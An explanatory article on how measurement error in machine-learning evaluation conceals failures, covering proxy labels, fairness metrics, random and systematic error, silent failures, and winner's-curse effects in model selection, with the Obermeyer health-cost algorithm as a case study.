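# How measurement error hides failures in machine learning

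## What it means to measure a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reading the program rarely shows whether it works, because its rules are numbers adjusted by an algorithm. Developers and buyers therefore test it to get scores, such as the share of correct answers or the difference in error rates between men and women, and rely heavily on those scores when deciding whether to use the system.

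Measurement error is the difference between a system's score and the true value of the property the score is meant to capture. Small errors matter little, but a large error in the system's favor can let it pass every test while failing the people it serves. How many of the serious failures in machine learning have this cause is disputed, and understanding the dispute requires knowing how scores are produced.

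### From patient records to a release decision

A hypothetical hospital network runs a care programme in which nurses visit patients with complicated illnesses, check their medicines and arrange their appointments. There are too few nurses for everyone, so the network wants software that identifies the patients with the greatest health need. Its staff gather past records, each containing a patient's age, diagnoses and treatments, along with an answer for the software to predict. A learning algorithm uses these training examples to produce a function that converts any patient's details into a risk score between 0 and 1. Patients whose scores pass a threshold get a place in the programme. The function and the threshold together make a classifier, a standard arrangement described in the textbook chapter *Classification*.

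The staff want the program to predict health need, which is a construct, a property that people want to know about but can't observe directly. The records contain bills but no measure of need, so the staff have the program predict the cost of each patient's care over the following year. Cost is then a proxy, something on record that stands in for the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes real care-management models of this design and points out that the substitution replaces a hard estimate of who will benefit with a simple forecast of future bills from past ones. It also introduces the assumption that patients whose care costs more have greater health needs.

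A label is the recorded answer against which an evaluator scores a model's output. The staff might label a patient positive if next year's cost exceeds some amount, but someone has to choose the amount, the period and the bills that count. Labels that rest on human judgement involve more decisions. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss counting demeaning passages in a text generator's output. Sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers could do the counting, each with different strengths, and all of them would need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to settle what counts as demeaning before they settle how to count it, partly because people outside the profession can more easily join a debate about the first question.

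Next, the staff need patients to test on. The usual practice is to split the records into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that the field depends on: researchers may do anything with the training set, and they rank the models on the test set. A benchmark is a public version of this, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models. Testing on records that the algorithm was not trained on shows whether its patterns hold beyond its training examples. Whether they hold at another hospital, or for next year's patients, depends on the population that the test set represents. *Learning by Design* (2021), a guide to the human choices in building a model, says that test data would ideally be an unbiased and representative sample of the cases the model will be used on. Sometimes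 the records cannot provide such a sample. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its files hold no outcomes for the people it turned away. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem as selective labels.

The evaluator also picks a metric, which is a rule that turns a system's behaviour on some data into a number, and a threshold, which sets how high a risk score must be to lead to action. Finally, the evaluator decides how thoroughly to look for failures, since a limited search finds few even when there are many. The evaluator could compute one average over the whole test set, break the results down by age and sex, or alter individual records to see how easily the system's answer changes.

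The hospital network then compares the numbers with the standard it has set and makes its decision. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) raises two questions at this stage, whether the model is good enough and whether it is better than some alternative. The paper also distinguishes evaluations that compare learning algorithms from evaluations that predict what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting, with its staff, other software and habits. A researcher comparing algorithms can reasonably leave nurses out of the test, but the hospital network needs to know how the model will work with them, so the researcher's score only partly answers its question.

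### Metrics from one table of counts

Suppose the test set has 2,000 patients, half from group A and half from group B. The groups might be two sexes, two ethnic groups or two regions. The label is "high cost", and "flagged" means the classifier would offer the patient a place.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high cost (true positives) | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged, not high cost (false positives) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
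| Not flagged, high cost (false negatives) | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged, not high cost (true negatives) | 720 | 810 | 1,530 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, here (240 + 1,530) / 2,000, or 88.5%. A classifier that flags nobody would still reach 85%, because it would be right about all 1,700 patients without high costs. *Classification* gives the similar example of a classifier that predicts that no individual will die in a traffic accident in the coming year, which is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk.

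Other metrics use only part of the table. The true positive rate is the share of high-cost patients whom the classifier flags, 240 out of 300, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of the remaining patients whom it flags, 170 out of 1,700, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have high costs, 240 out of 410, or about 59%.

The choice among these matters because accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, as Hutchinson and colleagues note. If the two error counts were exchanged, so that the classifier missed 170 high-cost patients and wrongly flagged 60 others, accuracy would stay at 88.5%. But the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 43%, and more than half the patients the programme is meant to find would go without a nurse.

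Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule flags every patient whose probability of high cost exceeds one half. If missing a high-cost patient instead does four times as much harm as wasting a place, then leaving out a patient with probability *p* has an expected harm of 4*p*, and flagging them has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Flagging does less expected harm when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. The area under the curve (AUC), a common metric that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

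Risk scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should turn out to have high costs. Calibration is useful, but a program can be calibrated without distinguishing between patients at all. Since 15% of the patients in the table have high costs, a program that gave every patient a score of 0.15 would be calibrated on this test set.

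Group-fairness metrics compare such numbers between subgroups, the parts of a test population that share one or more attributes. Three are common:

- Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Both groups have 80% and 10%.
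- Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires a flag to be right equally often. It is right 67% of the time in group A and 47% in group B.

So the same classifier, on the same patients, passes one fairness test and fails two. Mitchell and colleagues associate equal error rates with the viewpoint of the people being assessed, who want to be treated the same as others with the same outcome. They associate equal precision with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows only the prediction when deciding. Fairness is itself a construct, and the table doesn't show which of the three tests comes closest to measuring it.

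Mitchell and colleagues also describe three assumptions behind most measures of predictive performance. The first is that each decision can be evaluated separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. The second is that an error counts the same whoever suffers it, although being refused a loan for education is very different from being refused one for a holiday home. The third is that all decisions can be evaluated as a single batch, which leaves out any change in how people behave once they know the decision rule.

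### What a larger test set can and cannot repair

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Its entry on *measurement error* defines the term as a measured value minus a reference value, and two further entries split the error into parts. Systematic error, for the JCGM, is the part that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and its average over endless repetitions JCGM takes to be zero as a rule. Applied to a test of a classifier, this gives

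score = true value + systematic error + random error.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the two parts with height. If someone measures a person many times with an accurate ruler, the readings vary with the angle of the ruler and the position of the observer's eye, but their average approaches the true height. Averaging doesn't correct the heights people state on dating websites, because both men and women overstate them, men more often and by more. A larger sample of profiles gives a steadier average, but it is still too high, by different amounts for men and women.

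*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each answer is either right or wrong, and a system gets a fraction *s* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random part of the score, is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of their long-run average.

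If doctors at the hospital could examine every patient and establish actual need, the classifier would be right 82.5% of the time. It is right 88.5% of the time on average when measured against cost. Using cost as a proxy for need therefore adds a systematic error of six percentage points.

| Patients in the test set | Standard error (points) | Range holding 95% of scores | Systematic error (points) |
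|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 82.2% to 94.8% | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 87.1% to 89.9% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 87.9% to 89.1% | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 88.4% to 88.6% | 6.0 |

Increasing the number of patients a hundredfold cuts the random error to a tenth but leaves the systematic error at six points. With 100 patients, the range is wide enough to include the true value of 82.5%, and a careful reader would hesitate to conclude much. With 10,000, the range is narrow and the true value lies well outside it, so the extra data make a wrong answer look more certain. Anyone who knows the size of a systematic error can subtract it. The dangerous errors are the ones nobody has noticed, and the scatter of the scores does not reveal them.

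The formula for random error assumes that questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related ones, such as ten questions about one passage of text or several visits by one patient. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. The uncertainty also depends on which true value the score estimates. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so two models may differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, describes every evaluation of a language model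 as an experiment with a noisy result and criticizes much of the literature for reporting that result as if it were exact.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to low variance and validity to freedom from statistical bias, but they define validity more broadly, to include what a measurement means and the consequences of using it. A kitchen scale that always reads 500 grams too high is perfectly reliable but useless for a recipe. Validity depends on the conclusion as well as the number, so 88.5% may be good support for the claim that the classifier predicts high bills but poor support for the claim that it finds the sickest patients. Validity is also a matter of degree. Social scientists have developed ways to check it, and *Neither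 Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models used to judge other systems' output.

### Robustness and the word "trustworthy"

A system is robust to natural shift if it keeps working when the data it is used on differ from its training and test data for ordinary reasons, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

Robustness to deliberately altered inputs is a separate property. An opponent makes changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice, to cause the system to err. A common metric is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the evaluator allows.

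Both properties belong to trustworthy machine learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), covers four subjects: performance beyond the training distribution, explanations of a model's answers, estimates of its uncertainty, and evaluation. It names fairness, privacy and security, misuse, environmental cost and governance as other core parts of the field that it leaves out. A good score on a test set drawn from the training distribution is little evidence that a system is trustworthy in these ways. In one of the book's examples, a car classifier relies on the highway in the background. It can score very well when every test photograph of a car includes a road, but fail when the cars are somewhere else.

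## The argument that measurement lets failures pass undetected

If the hospital network requires 85% accuracy but tests its classifier only against patients' bills, it will release a classifier that is less than 85% accurate when measured against their actual need. Some researchers argue that failures in machine learning go unnoticed mainly because of measurement errors like this one. Judging that argument requires a definition of "unnoticed" that excludes failures people saw and did nothing about.

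### What counts as an undetected failure

A system fails when a property people need from it falls short of the level they need. The failure is undetected while every measurement in use stays within its passing range, the values the people in charge agreed beforehand to accept. In symbols, if the measurements in use are *M*₁, …, *M*ₖ and their passing ranges are *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ, the failure is undetected while *M*ᵢ lies in *R*ᵢ for every *i*. The network needs 85% accuracy on health need and gets 82.5%, so the classifier is failing. The only measurement in use is 88.5%, which is within its passing range, so the failure is undetected.

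Setting the passing line beforehand matters because anyone who can move it after seeing a score can make nearly any score pass. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on the model family of that name, found at least seven papers whose authors settled part of the design, metric or threshold after the evaluation.

Other failures can look the same from outside. If the network's doctors had checked need and reported 82.5%, and a manager had released the program anyway because the contract was signed, the manager would have ignored a measurement that worked. If an analyst had found 82.5% and written 88.5% in the summary for the board, the analyst would have misreported a failure that the test had caught. A failure can also begin after testing. If the classifier met the standard in March and lost accuracy in June, when the hospitals changed how they record diagnoses, the March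 score would still have been correct for March. The June failure would go undetected if the network kept measuring and its monthly scores stayed above 85%. A network that measured nothing after March also satisfies the definition, but only trivially. It makes sense to count such cases separately because they involve no choice between measurements.

Under this definition, a failure is undetected if no measurement reveals it, even if someone has noticed it. For example, a nurse may notice that very sick patients never appear on the list and give warnings that nobody acts on. The failure is still undetected if the network keeps no count of such complaints.

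### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a similar definition. A failing system shows evaluation blindness if its measurements are indistinguishable, within some tolerance, from those of a working system, and no other signal in use exposes the difference. Because Bajaj compares measurements with those of a working system rather than with a pass mark, the two definitions can disagree. Suppose a failure causes a classifier that normally scores 95% to drop to 86%, and the pass mark is 85%. The failure is undetected under the earlier definition, but it is not a case of evaluation blindness, because 86% is an unusual score for that classifier.

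Bajaj distinguishes structural from incidental blindness to failures. Blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a working one, and incidental if a known measurement would have exposed the failure but nobody had implemented it. In one of the paper's examples, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. Nothing in the system checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies, although such a check was possible.

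Whether blindness is structural or incidental depends on what counts as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug that made a popular open-source library for training language models get one ratio wrong while the usual training curves looked healthy. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also says that auditing the individual ratios could find the bug, and the program computed those ratios as it ran.

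Whether developers can detect a failure also depends on how much compute they have. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on people's own devices, found that no low-compute signal from a single answer separated the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers. Asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers did separate them, so a developer with only enough compute for one answer per question will miss these errors.

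### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People decide whether to release a system largely on the strength of scores.
2. Those scores can stay within their passing range while the system fails.
3. This happens often, and the failures matter.
4. In most such cases, a feasible alternative measurement would have caught the failure.
5. So the choice of measurement is the main reason these failures go undetected.

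### What researchers measure

Release decisions mostly happen inside companies and public bodies, but surveys of evaluation practice cover research papers. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 earlier surveys from fields including language processing, computer vision and recommender systems. They found that evaluation was an obstacle common to many of them, and that reported advances often disappeared under closer scrutiny.

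A year later, Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 200 papers. Half were on language processing, 20 from each annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2017 to 2021. The other half were on computer vision, 25 from each meeting of CVPR, a leading conference, from 2019 to 2021, and 25 from a 2021 conference on medical imaging. The team divided up the papers and labelled them by hand. Of the 200, 195 evaluated a machine-learning model.

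| Practice | Papers out of 195 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | 76 | 39% |
| F-score or overlap | 74 | 38% |
| Precision and similar | 48 | 25% |
| AUC and similar | 44 | 23% |
| Test data like the training data | 175 | 90% |
| Test data unlike the training data | 53 | 27% |
| Statistical significance | 31 | 16% |
| Error bars or another measure of spread | 26 | 13% |

One paper can appear in several rows. The F-score combines precision with the true positive rate, and overlap metrics do something equivalent for image regions. None of the 73 CVPR papers with an evaluation reported statistical significance, and Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in the sample. Researchers followed these practices when comparing algorithms, so they are only indirect evidence about release decisions. But developers may adopt the same practices when they judge a product, and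 that risk prompted the survey.

More recent surveys cover narrower fields, so they can't show whether practice has improved overall. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 studies on predicting where software contains bugs. Only 46 used significance tests, and 28 of those adjusted for running several tests. The median number of tests was 24. With the usual 5% threshold, 24 independent comparisons between equally good models would produce at least one false "significant" difference about 71% of the time. *Typed Decision Models* found that 12 of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their headline results.

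Hutchinson and colleagues also identified six assumptions behind treating accuracy on a test set as a measure of fitness for use. Each lets the evaluator leave something out. In the care programme, an evaluator who makes these assumptions judges the classifier only by its direct consequences, which leaves out whether patients agreed to the use of their records. The evaluator reduces the hospitals to a table of inputs and recorded answers, which leaves out the nurses. The evaluator ignores the inputs once the classifier has made its predictions, and so cannot see whether the errors fall on particular kinds of patient. The evaluator also puts every harm and benefit on a single numerical scale, counts all errors as equally bad, and assumes that future patients will be like the test patients. A failure in any of the areas left out can occur without changing the accuracy score.

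Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a decision service already in use that had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy traffic, it skipped some of its data and fell back on a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed normal while the decisions got worse, and engineers saw the problem only by comparing slow periods with later outcomes, such as how often people overrode a decision. Pandey describes seven failure modes of this sort and rates five common metrics and benchmarks on whether they detect them. None detects more than two, even counting partial detection. The ratings are Pandey's own and accompany a proposed replacement, but examples like the decision service are enough to show that scores can stay good during a failure.

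### How often failures stay silent

Bajaj tried to count how many failures were silent, meaning that no alert fired and people learned of the failure from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The dataset holds 50 incidents, 36 from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, and 14 synthetic ones built from anonymised patterns at companies. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

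That percentage is not very reliable. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, which they are not, the standard-error formula would put the true share anywhere from about 36% to 69%. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second rater, Pandey, agreed on the type of failure in all 20 incidents in a subsample but did not rate whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation itself, a class that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that class, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%.

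The labels are also inconsistent in places. The paper opens with an example of a failure that no measurement flagged, in which a lawyer's brief cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. But its table of sample incidents lists the detection of this failure as "delayed" rather than "silent". Another of its opening examples, the UK Post Office's Horizon system, is conventional accounting software rather than machine learning.

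Public records could overstate or understate the share of failures that are silent. They could overstate it because engineers tend to fix failures that set off an alarm, and many of those never reach a court or a newspaper. But *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that runs language models, argues that incident records contain too few silent failures because most organisations have no means of noticing them. Failures that are still silent today appear in no record. The count therefore shows that silent failures occur regularly among serious public incidents, but not how common they are overall.

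Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examines a single system closely, a personal assistant built on language models. It had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of parts of the code, and 827 further checks of its configuration and behaviour. Wu analysed in full 22 silent failures that it had over eight weeks. The study left out failures that weren't silent, so it can't show what share were. The silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output while the automatic tests kept passing. In one case, a bug put an error page where the language model expected news, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, which the assistant delivered as a routine digest. Wu also discovered that 67 of the checks had been running empty commands for months, so they could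 not have failed whatever the system did.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

If "undetected" just means that every measurement in use stayed within its range, then the measurements missed every undetected failure by definition. A critic could fairly call the argument empty if it didn't also include the premise that a feasible test could have caught most of these failures. That premise can be false, and if it is, the choice of measurement is not to blame for them.

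The argument therefore depends heavily on what "feasible" means. A reasonable reading is that people could have made the measurement before the harm, using methods known at the time and resources proportionate to the stakes, without knowing in advance what would go wrong. Bajaj judges that most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures in the dataset were incidental, meaning that a known measurement would have caught them, but gives no count.

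Failures are hardest to catch when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Wu reviewed 15 of the assistant's incidents and found that the system's configuration checks had prevented none of them, while checks written afterwards could stop 87% from happening again. Before each incident, nobody had a particular reason to write the relevant check rather than one of countless others, though someone reading the incident reports afterwards might conclude that a simple check would have caught nearly all these failures.

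General methods avoid this problem. People can regularly read a sample of the assistant's output, or ask doctors to examine some of the hospital's patients, without knowing which failure to expect. Most of Wu's failures were found by reading output. The premise is therefore stronger for failures that a broad check would have revealed than for those that only a custom-made test could have caught.

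### Two hospitals with the same model

Others object that measurement only conceals failures, while biased training data, training objectives and product decisions cause them. On this view, effort would achieve more if spent on better data than on better tests. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), who argue in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* that poor evaluation is responsible for persistent unfairness, reply that without dependable measurement nobody can tell whether a change to the data reduced the harm or only moved it elsewhere.

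Suppose two hospitals, Northside and Southside, buy the same classifier for the same mix of patients, and both require 85% accuracy. Northside tests it against bills, gets a score near 88.5% and starts using it. Southside pays doctors to assess the needs of 1,000 patients, gets a score near 82.5% and rejects it. (Southside's score would reach 85% by chance only about one time in fifty.) Because the data, training and model are identical, the difference in tests explains why the failure went undetected at Northside but not at Southside.

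The classifier was bad at finding sick patients because it was trained to predict cost, a cause that the comparison does not reveal. A third hospital whose classifier was trained to predict need might have had no failure to detect, even if it used Northside's test.

Vladimirova and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four styles of request. They counted how often the text contained words from a list of stereotypes. Under their example audit rule, a model fails if the rate for any of the four groups exceeds 5%. The model passed when asked for a personnel memo, with a highest group rate of 4%, but failed when asked to continue a story, with a highest rate of 23%. Repeating the same prompts with different random seeds changed the highest rate much less, from 9.4% to 12.5%. The experiment shows that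 the verdict depends on the test, but it doesn't show which verdict is mistaken, because it can't settle which style is closer to what real users ask for.

### Choosing models by their scores

Bad measurement can also help cause the failures it conceals, because developers use scores to choose between models. The view that measurement merely conceals failures overlooks this. Suppose Northside had a choice of two classifiers. The one it bought scores 88.5% on cost and 82.5% on need, and a rival scores 86% on cost and 87% on need. Both pass Northside's test, so Northside chooses the one with the higher cost score, which is the one that fails its patients. With a better test, it would have bought the rival.

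*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how an error that is rare in the original model can become common once people select or train models on a score that doesn't detect it. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* summarises a study in which researchers trained thousands of models and compared their performance in two settings. Some of the models that did best on chest X-rays from one hospital did worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, even though their average performance there was still high.

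Selection causes trouble even when the test has no systematic error at all. Suppose ten models are each truly 90% accurate, and each takes its own independent test of 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.34 percentage points. Some models will be lucky and some unlucky, and whoever picks the highest score is likely to pick a lucky one. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the effect: on average the winner's score is too high by the standard error times *m*ₙ, the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws that maximum is about 1.54, so

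expected best score ≈ 90% + 1.54 × 1.34 ≈ 92%.

| Models tested | Expected maximum (*m*ₙ) | Best score, 500 items each | Best score, 5,000 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93.4% | 91.1% |

Each model's random error still averages zero, but choosing the highest score favors models whose error raised their scores, so the winning score tends to be too high. This can let an inadequate model pass. If the pass mark is 92%, a developer who tests one of these models will get a passing score about 8% of the time, while one who tests ten and submits the highest score will pass more than half the time.

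Careful testing puts a model at a disadvantage in such a contest. If one of the ten models were tested so thoroughly that it scored exactly 90%, it would come first only if the other nine all scored below their true level. Arbuzov makes the same calculation for an auction with ten bidders, one of whom knows exactly what the item is worth, and finds that this bidder wins about one time in five hundred.

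Models on a public benchmark normally answer the same questions, which reduces the effect because an easy set raises every model's score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, for example, the excess is multiplied by √0.5, falling from about 2.1 points to 1.5. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the bias builds up early in a shared test, while several models are still level, and becomes negligible once one has pulled ahead.

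Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, ranked the models again on each set, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its own score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this gap to the full number of tasks to estimate how much luck had raised the top score. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38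 points to 0.73.

A score inflated by a point or two can change which model ranks first, but it won't hide a severe failure. That risk grows when the test contains only a few cases of some kind, or when developers select models repeatedly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns about groups with only two examples in the data used for choosing a model. A model with a 50% chance of getting each example right has a 25% chance of getting both right. A developer who tries ten independent versions of such a model has a 94% chance of finding at least one with a perfect score on that group.

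Some language models improve themselves by repeated selection, in which a program proposes changes, tests them and keeps those that raise the score. On a test with a standard error of one point, a change that lowers true performance by one point will appear to help about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that when the program accepts such a change, the measured effect is too high by about 1.5 points on average, so the change appears to raise performance by about half a point. A program that accepted many such changes would get steadily worse while logging each one as an improvement.

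### From a cause to the main cause

It is easier to show that measurement is one cause of undetected failures than to show that it is the main one. Wu divided each incident into a trigger that started it, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it, and found all three in nearly every case. A missing measurement is a typical concealer, but removing the trigger would also have prevented the harm. *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yadav, 2025) lists measurement, mitigation and maintenance as things the field needs, without ranking them.

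Ranking the causes of failures would require counting the failures and judging, for each one, what would have happened with a better test. Suppose that a feasible test would have revealed 70 of 100 undetected failures. Measurement would then be the main reason that they went undetected. But if managers would have ignored the bad score in 40 of those 70 cases, better measurement would have prevented only 30 of the 100 failures. The other 70 would still have happened, 40 because managers ignored the warning and 30 because no feasible test existed.

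## Proxies and rival definitions of fairness

An evaluator can have plenty of accurate records and still measure the wrong thing, and a larger test set does not fix this. The labels may record an outcome other than the one people care about, as when the hospital network scored its classifier against bills. Or the evaluator may choose a metric based on one definition of fairness and report it to people who hold another.

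### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

The network's care programme has a real counterpart. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

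Outside researchers rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, predictions and results together. This hospital had all three, for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The team also needed a measure of health that didn't depend on spending, so they used the hospital's electronic health records to count each patient's active chronic conditions. From the same records they collected test results that show how severe common illnesses are, including blood pressure and HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar. Then they compared Black and white patients who had the same risk score.

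The Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients, and their test results were also worse. To estimate how this gap affected places on the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

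The gap almost vanished when the team compared costs instead of health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, and an evaluator who looked only at cost would have called the algorithm unbiased.

The two results are consistent because hospitals spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

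More accurate predictions of cost could not have revealed this. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,500 per condition on Black patients, and an algorithm predicts every patient's cost perfectly. A patient with a predicted cost of $6,000 is then either a white patient with three conditions or a Black patient with four. The algorithm has no error when tested against cost, yet it ranks the two patients as equally needy.

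Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading, because anyone who expected equal rates would have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm picked them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. But they also had more chronic conditions on average, 1.9 against 1.2 for white patients, so they needed places more.

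### Changing the target

To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients that each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
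|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the Black share, yet the models differ by only a few percentage points in how much cost or illness they capture. A developer comparing them on overall performance might therefore think the label hardly mattered. These figures are a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the much-quoted rise to 46.5%, because the simulated swap behind that rise used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance.

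Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band would have produced 26.9%.

The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

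This case suggests that a feasible measurement would have caught the failure. The manufacturer had the data and could run the check as soon as someone suggested it. The industry was used to a different test. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### After the study

Within days, New York's Department of Financial Services told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

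A federal rule that followed in 2024 requires hospitals and insurers to take steps to find out whether their patient-care algorithms use information related to race, sex, age or other protected traits, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. In June 2026, after a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, the US Department of Health and Human Services said in a notice that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). A hospital that checked only whether race was among the inputs would have passed the 2019 algorithm, because the manufacturer had left race out and the bias came from the label.

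Researchers have kept studying the case with a synthetic dataset that the original team released to protect patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, as well as more Black patients.

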